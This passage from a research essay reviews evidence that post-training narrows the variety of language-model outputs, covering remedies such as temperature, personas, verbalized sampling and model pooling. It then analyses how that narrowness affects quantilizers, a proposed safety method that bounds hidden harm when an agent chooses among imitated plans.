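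The researchers then added one metaphor per topic and trained the model again. When the new metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, didn't take hold at all, even after 14 passes through the training data.

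However, the sandwich did become a favourite when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. So fine-tuning can introduce a new favourite, contrary to the paper's conclusion that it can only amplify old ones. Seven copies are less than 1% of this small data set, and a few models writing millions of training examples could easily repeat an image more often than that. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data. That is a fair point about rivers, but fine-tuning could still be the source of other habits.

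The food metaphors also had an effect that the paper doesn't emphasise. The model never used them, but the average share of its most common images fell from 39% to 32%. The drop could be chance variation between training runs. If the drop is real, unusual examples could make a model's writing more varied even when the model doesn't copy them.

Prompts alone also made the pretrained Llama favour rivers, whether they used the "happy to help" opening or a few familiar examples. After three well-known metaphors, such as a comparison with a rollercoaster, 82% of its time metaphors compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. After three less conventional ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, only 27% used a river and 2% a thief, with the rest spread over 26 other images.

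A person who had just read three clichés might well add a fourth, so this result is compatible with good imitation. The "happy to help" opening is harder to interpret because recent pretraining text includes chatbot answers, and the model may be predicting what a chatbot would say. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge.

### How both explanations can be right

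A model can have a mild preference after pretraining that later training makes much stronger. In theory, standard preference training changes the probability of an answer x from p(x) to

p′(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Σᵧ p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward, the sum runs over all possible answers, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a pretrained model compares time to a river in 20% of its answers, and rivers get a reward 2β higher than everything else. (Raters who prefer familiar text could cause such an advantage.) Rivers then rise to 65%. If a sandwich got the same advantage but started at 0.01%, it would reach only 0.07%.

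In this example, post-training causes most of the narrowing, but pretraining largely determines which answer becomes more common. Every other idea becomes rarer. An idea that started at 1% would fall to 0.44%, and its chance of being absent from a batch of 100 answers would rise from 37% to 64%.

The number 7 fits this pattern, since it was already the pretrained model's most common choice. But amplification can't explain every case, because Fortier and colleagues found that the image a pretrained Llama used most often was not always the most common one after post-training. They suspect that pretrained models have several competing preferences and that the prompt or training data determines which one appears.

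Researchers disagree about how to fix the problem. Fortier and colleagues doubt that changes to post-training alone will be enough. Karouzos and colleagues are more hopeful about post-training, but they think broader examples may only slow the loss of variety and that the training methods would also have to change. Neither team tested a full post-training process designed to preserve variety.

### Pretrained models and human writers

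A developer choosing a model to imitate human writers needs to know how close the pretrained model comes to people, as well as how it compares with an assistant. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, provide one of the better comparisons. They cut off 3,353 human stories at four points and had OLMo 32B write the rest, five times from each point, before post-training and after each stage of it. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a set of writing workshops and StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

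The table shows how much writing style, measured with embeddings, varied from story to story. The variation among the original human endings is set to 1. In the "with instruction" column, the pretrained model also received a written request to continue the story.

| Stories | Pretrained | Pretrained, with instruction | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
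|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Workshops | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On the workshop and StoryStar stories, the pretrained model's style was nearly as varied as people's, while the finished model's was only a third to a half as varied as people's. This suggests that post-training is the main cause of the narrowing, at least for style, and that a model can learn from human text without losing most of its variety.

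The pretrained model looks worse on the *New Yorker* stories. Its figure of 3.02 means that its style varied far more than people's, which is also a failure of imitation. Its endings averaged about 500 words but only 12 sentences, so many were probably rambling. The temperature of 1.2 would also have added to the variation. The instruction alone cut the figure to 0.70, with no change to the model's parameters, and post-training then roughly halved it. This row therefore supports both sides of the argument.

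Other pretrained models were less varied than people. The pretrained Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.47 and 0.67 on the three sets of stories, and its post-trained version scored between 0.09 and 0.29. The pretrained Qwen2.5-32B scored about 0.4 on the *New Yorker* and workshop stories, and post-training slightly increased its variety on the workshop stories. So some narrowing can occur before post-training, though how much depends heavily on the model.

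A model with more varied writing isn't always closer to people in other ways. In the human endings to the *New Yorker* stories, 41% of sentences expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, according to an automated classifier. The share was 79% for the pretrained OLMo, 37% after fine-tuning and 21% at the end of post-training. On all three sets of stories, the fine-tuned version came closest to the human average. For some purposes, an early post-trained version might therefore imitate people better than the pretrained one.

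The finished model also continued every set of stories in almost the same style, even though the human styles were very different. That would be a serious weakness in a system meant to plan as a particular person would.

Li and colleagues had only one human ending for each story, so they couldn't measure how much different people's endings to the same story would vary. Peeperkorn and colleagues had 50 human stories for each of 53 Reddit prompts, all written before chatbots were common. They used five pretrained models and their post-trained versions to generate 50 stories per prompt, then estimated how much of the range of human stories the models covered. Post-training reduced this coverage. But each model story began with about the first 20 tokens of a human one, so people supplied some of the variety. The coverage score also pooled all 53 prompts, so it is a poor guide to whether a model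 produces the rarer plots for any one prompt.

Neither study covers plans or counts distinct ideas. A direct test would ask many people and a pretrained model the same question, such as how to shorten a hospital's waiting list, and count how many of the people's ideas the model also produces. The researchers would have to choose the prompt carefully, because opening with "Happy to help" could make the model look narrower than it is, and opening with part of someone's proposal would give it human ideas to build on.

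## Whether missing ideas are rare or out of reach

A model can miss a human idea for two reasons. The idea may be improbable, in which case enough samples will turn it up, or it may be out of reach, meaning that the model won't produce it under any reasonable prompt. (A prompt that contains the idea doesn't count, since almost any model can repeat a plan it has just read.)

If an idea has probability p in each draw, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent draws is

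1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability per draw | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It's hard to tell the last two rows apart by sampling, because an idea that never appears in 1,000 draws could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

An idea's probability also depends on the prompt. Suppose an idea has no chance of appearing under 19 prompts and a 5% chance per answer under a 20th. Someone who draws 1,000 answers from one of the 19 will never see it, while someone who draws 50 from each of the 20 has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. Some remedies try to even out the probabilities under a single prompt, and others change the prompt, the model or its training.

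### Temperature and min-p sampling

Raising the temperature increases variety a little. In tests by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4o's product ideas scored 0.618 for variety (1 minus the average similarity) at temperature 0 and 0.679 at temperature 1, while the students' ideas scored 0.773. Above 1, the output often turned into nonsense, so there was little room to raise the temperature further.

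D K and Hatzel generated stories at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 with versions of OLMo 7B from three training stages. For the version with only supervised fine-tuning, an automated judge matched stories with others by the same version 99% of the time at the lowest temperature and 77% at the highest. The match rates for the two later versions hardly changed with temperature, and top-p settings had no consistent effect on any of the three.

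In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show why raising the temperature can fail. They asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some such tasks, the top answer's score was more than 14 points above the next one's. With a gap of 14, the odds against the second answer are about 1.2 million to one at temperature 1 and 1,100 to one at temperature 2, the highest setting available. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, which would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens likely to be drawn. Parikh also notes that companies that host models don't reliably apply the temperature setting.

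Min-p sampling drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. When Jiang and colleagues used it, 81% of pairs of answers to the same prompt still had a similarity above 0.7, and they concluded that training would have to change. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence about whether different prompts would work, and that Jiang and colleagues never showed that a change in training would. They also cite an earlier reanalysis of human ratings that min-p's inventors had collected. It found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in diversity or quality. If min-p doesn't increase variety in general, its failure here isn't evidence that training has to change.

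### Telling the model what to avoid

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Forbidding the most common answer often just shifts the model to the next most common one, as it did with character names and condiments.

D K and Hatzel tried a stronger version with stories. The models in a group took turns writing, and each was given all the group's earlier stories and an instruction to write something as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the judge still matched models' stories with one another far more often than with human stories.

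Schaeffer and colleagues got a more encouraging result from five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, tested on 15 models and 12 topics. One addressed a poet known for startling imagery, and another told the model to guess what most language models would write and do something else. Each rewording produced more spread than the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics and measures. The poet prompt more than tripled one measure of how many directions the pooled embeddings spread in, from 13.8 to 44.8. Longer answers can't explain the gains, because the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

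Differences between the studies could explain these findings. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much one-line metaphors differed from one another, without comparing them with human work, so new imagery or wording could raise the score. D K and Hatzel's judge compared the plots of whole stories and could only pick the closer match, not measure how close it was. Suppose a prompt reduced the average similarity between models' stories from 0.9 to 0.7, while their similarity to human stories stayed at 0.5. The judge would still usually choose the model's story, so the test could miss a real improvement. The judge was also a small trained model that agreed with human readers only 77% of the time. Showing a model many earlier stories could also make its new stories more like them, a risk that the rewordings in the metaphor study did not carry.

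In the metaphor study's own count of ideas, the strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be chance. If the other ideas shared the freed probability in proportion to their original shares, an idea at 1% would rise to 1.25%, and its chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers would rise from 63% to 72%. An idea at 0.01% would still be very unlikely to appear.

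We don't know whether the metaphors got worse, because Schaeffer and colleagues didn't rate their quality. The share of answers the labelling model couldn't assign to a single idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. This may be a sign that more answers were muddled, though some of them may be inventive.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called verbalized sampling in 2025. The user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee.

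The case for the method starts from typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Suppose the reward for an answer x includes a bonus of α ln p(x), where p(x) is its probability before preference training. Putting this bonus into the standard formula for preference training, in which β sets how strongly the model is held to its starting point, gives

p′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + α/β)

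When α equals β, every probability is squared before rescaling. An idea that was 20 times as common as another becomes 400 times as common. No idea's probability falls to zero, so if typicality bias were the only cause, the missing ideas would all be rare rather than out of reach.

The bias toward typical output applies to whatever the model is asked for. A request for one joke favors one particular joke, but a request for five jokes with their probabilities favors a typical list of five, which may be closer to the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining.

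Typicality bias is unlikely to be the whole cause. Jang and colleagues compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on five tasks like the 70/30 one. Post-training made the answers less accurate even for Mistral 7B, which its developer says was fine-tuned on examples without preference training from human feedback. Karouzos and colleagues found a large loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning, which also suggests another cause. But the method could work even if this explanation for it is incomplete.

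The method's main limit is the length of the list. Five jokes can contain at most five ideas, so a user looking for a one-in-a-thousand idea would need very long lists or many different lists. Answers further down a list could also be worse. The best recent tests of the method can't detect this because they use survey questions, which have no better or worse answers.

### Describing people and imitating them

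Those tests do show that models can often describe the variety in people's answers much better than they can reproduce it. Jang and colleagues took 100 Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas. To match the real results, 46% of the answers would have had to move to a different option. When GPT-4o instead estimated the percentages for the whole population in a single call, the error was 22%. Verbalized sampling did about as well.

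The personas' answers also varied little. In repeated tests, personas gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations of persona and question. A real person might also give the same answer every time, but a persona built from six facts, such as age, income and party, stands for many people who disagree. Choosing personas to match the actual respondents didn't help.

On tasks where the prompt stated the target, such as the 70/30 split, describing reduced the error from 52% to 3%, but the model only had to repeat the target.

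In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. The table shows the error in predicting people's first moves in nine versions of economic games. The error is the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the predicted choices would have to move to match the human ones.

| Model | Error when sampled | Error when describing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
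| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, is the exception. It samples better than the general-purpose models but describes much worse. Even for the other models, describing wasn't better on every task. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites an earlier study in which described percentages beat both reading the probabilities directly from the model and having it write out 30 sample answers in a row.

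So a model can hold information about human variety that its individual answers don't reveal. Always picking the same option is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned how often people choose the others. For someone who needs only the overall percentages, asking the model to describe them is the obvious choice, and it takes one call instead of a hundred.

In these tests the researchers supplied the options. Open-ended ideas are harder because the model has to list the options itself, and it can't give a probability to a plan it never lists. The models may also have recalled some of the descriptions rather than worked them out, since Pew publishes its results and the games are standard and widely written about. Nobody publishes such frequencies for people's plans to shorten a hospital's waiting list. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't add options that the model's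 learned probabilities exclude, and that nobody can check a description of a population without survey data.

For cases that need separate answers, they varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This cut the error on the Pew questions from 46% to 36% and made the differences between Democratic and Republican personas more realistic. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect on the error. On five open-ended survey tasks with four small models, paraphrasing the prompt raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.98, which is like multiplying the effective number of answers by 2.7, though more varied answers aren't necessarily closer to people's.

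### Training for variety

Prompts don't change a model's parameters, so a more lasting remedy may have to come from training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 650,000 examples drawn mostly from economic games and personality surveys. The models' match to the distribution of human answers improved by 46% to 63%, and their predictions for individual people by 4% to 12%. This is good evidence that imitation training can restore much of the variety in people's choices, though the examples were mostly numbers and survey options rather than stories or plans.

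Centaur's wider range of answers may come with lower accuracy. Its answers had 93% of the human spread on average, compared with 53% to 70% for six leading general-purpose models. But it answered 38% of the questions in an economics contest correctly, while the untuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size, got 66% right. A system that reproduces the range of human plans but reasons about them less well could be a poor planner.

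Developers could also change the rewards. A model rewarded for one answer at a time does best by always giving whichever answer scores highest. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead, so that repeating the best one no longer earns the most reward, but they haven't tried it. Parikh notes that post-training methods designed to preserve variety already exist. Rewarding variety can be risky because, as *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out, a different solution can pass an automatic check and still be dangerous or expensive. This is a particular worry for plans, where a check is unlikely to cover everything that could go wrong.

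### Newer models, pooling and personas

Terwiesch and colleagues compared the widest range of remedies on one task, generating product ideas for college students. In most conditions, the model wrote 2,000 ideas in batches of 100, and the researchers randomly selected 100 of the 2,000 to compare with the students' ideas.

| Source of ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
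| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students chose | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4o drafting, comparing and revising its ideas | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.682 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.680 |
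| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o making its ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

Changing the model made a large difference. GPT-4 Turbo closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the original GPT-4 and the students. Newer models were not consistently better, however, as o3-mini was among the newest and repeatedly generated ideas for desk organisers. All of these models date from February 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

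The pool combined GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its variety was not clearly different from the students', and Terwiesch and colleagues recommend pooling as an easy default. But the pool's variety score was only 0.007 better than that of GPT-4 Turbo alone, a difference that could be chance. Pooling is better justified as protection for someone who doesn't know which models are varied and might otherwise pick a less varied one, such as o3-mini.

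Using GPT-4o alone with random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, worked about as well as pooling. Design constraints, such as a product that folds flat to fit in an envelope, helped somewhat less. The sonnets barely helped, so the added material apparently has to be relevant to the task. The set was also varied when GPT-4o wrote new solutions to problems taken from students' ideas, although people had done part of the work.

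When GPT-4o made its ideas bolder, they converged on a few features, especially scents. When each idea came from a fresh session, variety fell to the lowest level in the table, because GPT-4o had no access to the ideas it had already used. Fresh sessions are the natural way to get independent draws from an imitator, so repeated calls may not produce a varied set of plans.

More extreme prompts didn't reliably help either. Personas such as a time traveller or a sentient cloud produced less varied ideas than ordinary but diverse students. The best constraints were extreme but physically possible, such as requiring a product to work on the summit of Everest. They left a gap of 0.018 to the students, compared with 0.040 for impossible constraints, such as requiring a product to run on happiness.

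The eccentric prompts also moved GPT-4o's ideas away from the students' ideas and into new clusters, in areas that people had rarely explored. More variety therefore doesn't guarantee better coverage of human ideas. The research agents in *IdeaTaste* had the same problem when they were assigned topics.

Terwiesch and colleagues didn't have customers rate the ideas from any of these remedies, so the effect on quality is unknown. Requiring a product to fit inside a walnut shell, for example, could well make it harder to sell.

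### From 100 ideas to 1,000

The most direct test of coverage is whether a larger batch of model ideas gets closer to the ideas people had. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the embedding distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea.

| | 100 GPT-4o ideas | 1,000 GPT-4o ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from a student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea | 0.546 | 0.478 |
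| Distance for the hardest student idea to match | 0.762 | 0.711 |

The average distance was still falling at 1,000 ideas. The researchers describe coverage as almost reaching the human level, but they have no human figure to compare it with. They would need the average distance from each student idea to the nearest idea by another student. If that were also about 0.48, a thousand GPT-4o ideas would cover the students' range about as well as their classmates' ideas did, whereas a figure of 0.3 would mean that GPT-4o's coverage was still well short of the human level.

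The distance to the nearest idea also tends to fall as a batch grows, even if the new ideas are only variations on existing ones. The number of matched ideas is a stricter measure, and in *IdeaTaste* it levelled off well below the human level as the batches grew.

Some student ideas remained very hard to match. GPT-4o's closest attempt at the hardest one was still 0.711 away, nearly as far as two student ideas picked at random are from each other (about 0.78). Terwiesch and colleagues leave these hard-to-match ideas for future research and don't say what kinds of product they are. Distance from GPT-4's ideas was only weakly linked to lower purchase intent, so some of them could still be valuable.

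Student ideas that were hard to match may still be within reach of language models. The coverage test used only GPT-4o, and an idea that it proposes once in 2,000 draws would be absent from 1,000 independent draws 61% of the time. Researchers could look for the hardest-to-match student ideas in large samples from several models, using many personas and rewordings of the prompt. Any idea that turned up would be rare rather than out of reach. If an idea never appeared, it would be more likely to be out of reach, although no finite number of samples could prove it.

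## Choosing among imitated plans when the imitation is narrow

An agent that draws plans from an imitator still has to choose one. Always taking the highest-scoring plan is risky, because a score rarely covers everything people care about. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the quantilizer as a safer way to choose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that lowers cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. This plan might score well, but people would rarely choose it, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it either.

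### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, such as how often people would choose each one. It ranks the plans by estimated value, keeps the best ones until their combined probability reaches q, and picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan. An agent could approximate q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 plans from the base distribution, scoring them, and choosing one of the top ten at random.

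If h(a) is the probability that a person would choose plan a, the quantilizer's own probability Q(a) has a ceiling:

Q(a) ≤ h(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm from plan a that its estimated value leaves out, with 0 meaning no harm. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ h(a)c(a)

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary human behaviour, or 10 times at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01. If one person in a million would choose a disastrous plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most one time in 10,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden harm is. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates Taylor's proof that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same bound.

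The guarantee is useful only if people's ordinary plans are fairly safe and doing somewhat better than people is enough. It also doesn't cover hidden benefits. If ordinary plans often do much unseen good as well as much unseen harm, a quantilizer could multiply the harm while losing the good. The LessWrong post concludes that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation (q = 1) offers any guarantee. A narrow imitator worsens this problem if the plans it drops are the ones with hidden benefits.

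### Replacing people with an imitator

Nobody has a list of how often people would choose every possible plan, so a developer would probably use a language model as the base distribution. If the model proposes plan a with probability m(a), the quantilizer can choose that plan with probability at most m(a)/q. This limit keeps bad plans rare, but it can keep good ones rare too. Suppose people would propose an excellent plan 1% of the time. A quantilizer that drew from people's plans with q = 0.01 could choose it every time. If the model proposes it only 0.01% of the time, a quantilizer that draws from the model with the same q will choose it at most 1% of the time, however well it scores.

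Drawing more plans doesn't make a quantilizer with a fixed q more likely to choose the rare, excellent plan. Among a million draws, that plan would appear about 100 times, but the top 1% would contain 10,000 plans, so the agent would still choose it only about 1% of the time. To choose it every time, the agent would need q = 0.0001, which allows 10,000 times the base distribution's hidden harm. By contrast, an agent that takes the single best plan from a large batch can find rare plans by sampling more.

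The bound on harm can still be stated relative to human behaviour if the imitator never gives a plan more than K times its human probability, so that m(a) ≤ K h(a) for every plan. Then Q(a) ≤ K h(a)/q, and the expected hidden harm is at most K/q times that of ordinary human behaviour. With K = 3 and q = 0.1, the limit is 30 times instead of 10. The condition restricts only how much the imitator overstates a plan's probability, so an imitator can meet it while leaving out many human plans.

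### Two illustrations

The numbers in this section are invented. Suppose people choose equally often among ten types of plan, numbered 1 to 10 and each worth its number. One imitator proposes type 9 in 80% of its plans and types 6, 7, 8 and 10 in 5% each. Another proposes type 6 in 80% of its plans and types 4, 5, 7 and 8 in 5% each. The table shows the average worth of the plan a quantilizer would choose.

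| q | Drawing from people | Imitator that favours type 9 | Imitator that favours type 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 5.5 | 8.75 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

The two imitators are equally narrow, each with an effective number of 2.2 types compared with 10 for people. One is usually better than people, but the one that favours type 6 is worse as soon as the agent starts selecting, because it never proposes type 9 or 10. It would still pass a test of average quality, since its unselected plans are worth 6.0 on average, compared with 5.5 for people's.

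Narrowness can make the agent more or less safe. Suppose type 9 has a hidden flaw. With q = 0.5, a quantilizer drawing from people would choose it 20% of the time, twice as often as people do. A quantilizer drawing from the imitator that favours type 9 would choose it 90% of the time, nine times as often as people do. Here K is 8, so the bound would allow up to 16 times. But if type 10 had the flaw instead, an agent using the imitator that favours type 6 would never choose it.

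Small differences can also build up over a long plan. Suppose a plan requires the less popular option at each of ten steps, and people take that option 40% of the time while the imitator takes it 20% of the time. Halving the probability at each step makes the whole plan 1,024 times rarer. A set of 10,000 human plans would have a 65% chance of including it at least once, compared with 0.1% for 10,000 imitated plans. This is an extreme case. If a plan's value depends on just one unusual step, such plans would be half as common among imitated plans as among human ones.

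The guarantee weakens in the same way. An imitator that overstates the probability of each step in a plan by 10% could overstate the probability of a 100-step plan by a factor of nearly 14,000. Quantilizing one step at a time adds to the problem. With q = 0.5, it could make a particular ten-step plan 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for decisions with many steps, but it assumes that the hidden costs of different steps are independent.

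### Are imitators narrower than people?

The argument against building a quantilizer on a language model is that imitators produce a narrower range of plans, as well as stories, than people do, and the missing plans include valuable ones. The available remedies either fail or change the base distribution, in which case the quantilizer's guarantee no longer refers to ordinary human behaviour.

The evidence that imitators are narrower is much stronger for assistants than for pretrained models. On two of three sets of stories, the pretrained OLMo's style varied nearly as much as people's, while the finished assistant's varied far less. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the pretrained and assistant versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. Across 120 prompts, the largest group of similar answers typically made up 38% of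 the pretrained version's output and 97% of the assistant's.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect pretrained models to keep most of the human range. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how much of it a model loses. If h(y) is the probability of answer y in the human data and m(y) is its probability under the model, their measure is

Cov_N = P[h(y)/m(y) ≥ N]

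where y is an answer drawn from the human data. A value of 2% at N = 100 means that 2% of human answers are at least 100 times too rare in the model. They prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for taking the best of about N samples to work well.

Training a model to predict text encourages a low value of this measure because the penalty is logarithmic, so it keeps growing as the model makes a human answer rarer than it should be. Chen and colleagues show that, as the training data grow, this measure can improve faster than the model's average prediction error. This is a good objection to the idea that imitation itself produces narrow output.

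The theory still allows rare plans to disappear. If one person in 10,000 would propose a plan and the data contain 5,000 relevant answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes it. A model that exactly matched data without the plan would never propose it, even if it were the best one. The measure would barely change, because it weights plans by how common they are, and this one accounts for only 0.01% of human answers.

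The theory also assumes that the model can represent the human distribution. It treats each wording as a separate answer, so a model that expresses the same plans in different words could look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues leave a measure based on meaning to future work.

Reward training creates a different risk. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* describes an artificial problem in which the pretrained model gives the best answer at least one time in six. A standard training method then makes that answer extremely rare and takes a very long time to recover it, even though the average reward rises throughout. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model doesn't prevent this, but repeatedly resetting the comparison to the latest version of the model greatly reduces it. We don't know how often this happens in practice, but a developer who saw only the rising rewards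 wouldn't know that the best plan was disappearing.

### Does the narrowness extend to plans?

The closest evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues' study of research proposals, in which models matched human research ideas only 18% as often as human papers matched one another, though the human authors had more recent information. Li and colleagues' story experiment also suggests that planning is a weak point, since having a person write the plan made the stories more varied even when GPT-4 Turbo did everything else.

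Research proposals are unusual plans, though, because researchers get credit for doing something new, while someone planning a delivery route or an office move usually doesn't. People's plans for such routine tasks may vary less, so an imitator would have fewer kinds of plan to miss.

Average results are a poor guide to particular tasks. Suppose an imitator proposes the best plan 1% of the time on average. If the rate is 1% for every task, a batch of 100 plans will include the best one 63% of the time. But if the rate is 10% for one task in ten and zero for the rest, batches of 100 will include it for only about 10% of tasks. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the usual formula for the chance of finding at least one good answer always overestimates that chance when it uses an average of different success rates. An imitator could therefore cover people's plans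 well for familiar problems and miss nearly all the good ones for a new type of problem.

### Are the lost plans valuable?

Evidence is mixed on whether the missing ideas are valuable. Experts rated research papers about equally highly whether or not a model proposal had matched them, but student product ideas that were far from GPT-4's tended to score lower on purchase intent. GPT-4's product ideas were better on average, so it was more like the imitator that favours type 9.

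*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* reports a more controlled test in maths. A model generated a fixed number of solutions using between one and four different approaches, and a scoring model then selected one. Accuracy rose with the number of approaches, with gains of between 5% and a little over 10%. Because the model got no extra attempts, this is good evidence that variety itself can help. The result may not carry over to plans, because a maths problem has a correct answer and a second approach gives the model another way to reach it.

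A valuable plan is also useless if the agent can't recognise it. Bay and Yearick point out that as a model draws more samples, it becomes more likely to produce a correct answer at least once, but majority voting converges on its most common answer. They conclude that the main obstacle is recognising a right answer rather than producing one. A quantilizer relies on its scores, rather than a vote, to recognise good plans.

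Narrowness makes scoring errors more dangerous. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study agents that choose among a model's answers using an imperfect scorer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the answer the agent ought to choose, and let ε be the scorer's typical error on the model's answers. Their result implies that, in the worst case, every selection method falls short of the good answer by at least

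ε/(4√p)

With a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case loss is at least 0.05 when p is 1%, and at least 0.5 when p is 0.01%. This is because a scorer can be badly wrong about a rare plan with little effect on its typical error. So if an imitator makes a good plan rarer, the agent has less reason to trust the plan's score when it appears. These are worst cases, and a scorer that happened to be accurate on unusual plans would do much better.

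The same study proves that taking the best of N answers can give worse results when N is too large, because the agent finds more of the scorer's mistakes. In one test on school maths problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew. A quantilizer is partly protected against this because, with q fixed, the average size of the scoring error on its chosen plans is at most 1/q times the average for the base distribution, however many plans it draws.

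### Do the remedies preserve the guarantee?

Raising the temperature or using a pretrained model can restore variety, but often lowers quality. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, raising the assistant's temperature to 1.5 lowered quality by nearly five times as much as voting among the answers restored it. Voting over the pretrained model's answers also did worse than taking a single answer from the assistant. But voting is a poor substitute for a quantilizer, because it favours common answers over the rare good ones that a scorer might pick out.

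More training can make a rare plan common, but it may not add a missing one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with almost no initial chance of producing a target behaviour failed to learn it when rewarded only for success. They succeeded so rarely that they had almost nothing to learn from. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that training remains practical when the pretrained model already gives the correct answer a reasonable probability.

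The pretrained model may therefore be the best place to look for missing plans. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that pretrained models do worse than reward-trained ones when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but often catch up when both get many. According to the paper, such tests imperfectly measure what a model can reach. A quantilizer would also need a small q to benefit from plans that turn up only after many attempts.

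Personas, new prompts and pools of models all change the base distribution, which isn't always a problem. If people would choose a plan 1% of the time and a set of personas raises the imitator's rate from 0.01% to 1%, the imitator becomes more varied and more accurate. The guarantee weakens when a remedy makes a plan much more common than it is among people. If people would choose a plan one time in a million and a prompt raises the imitator's rate to 1%, K is at least 10,000.

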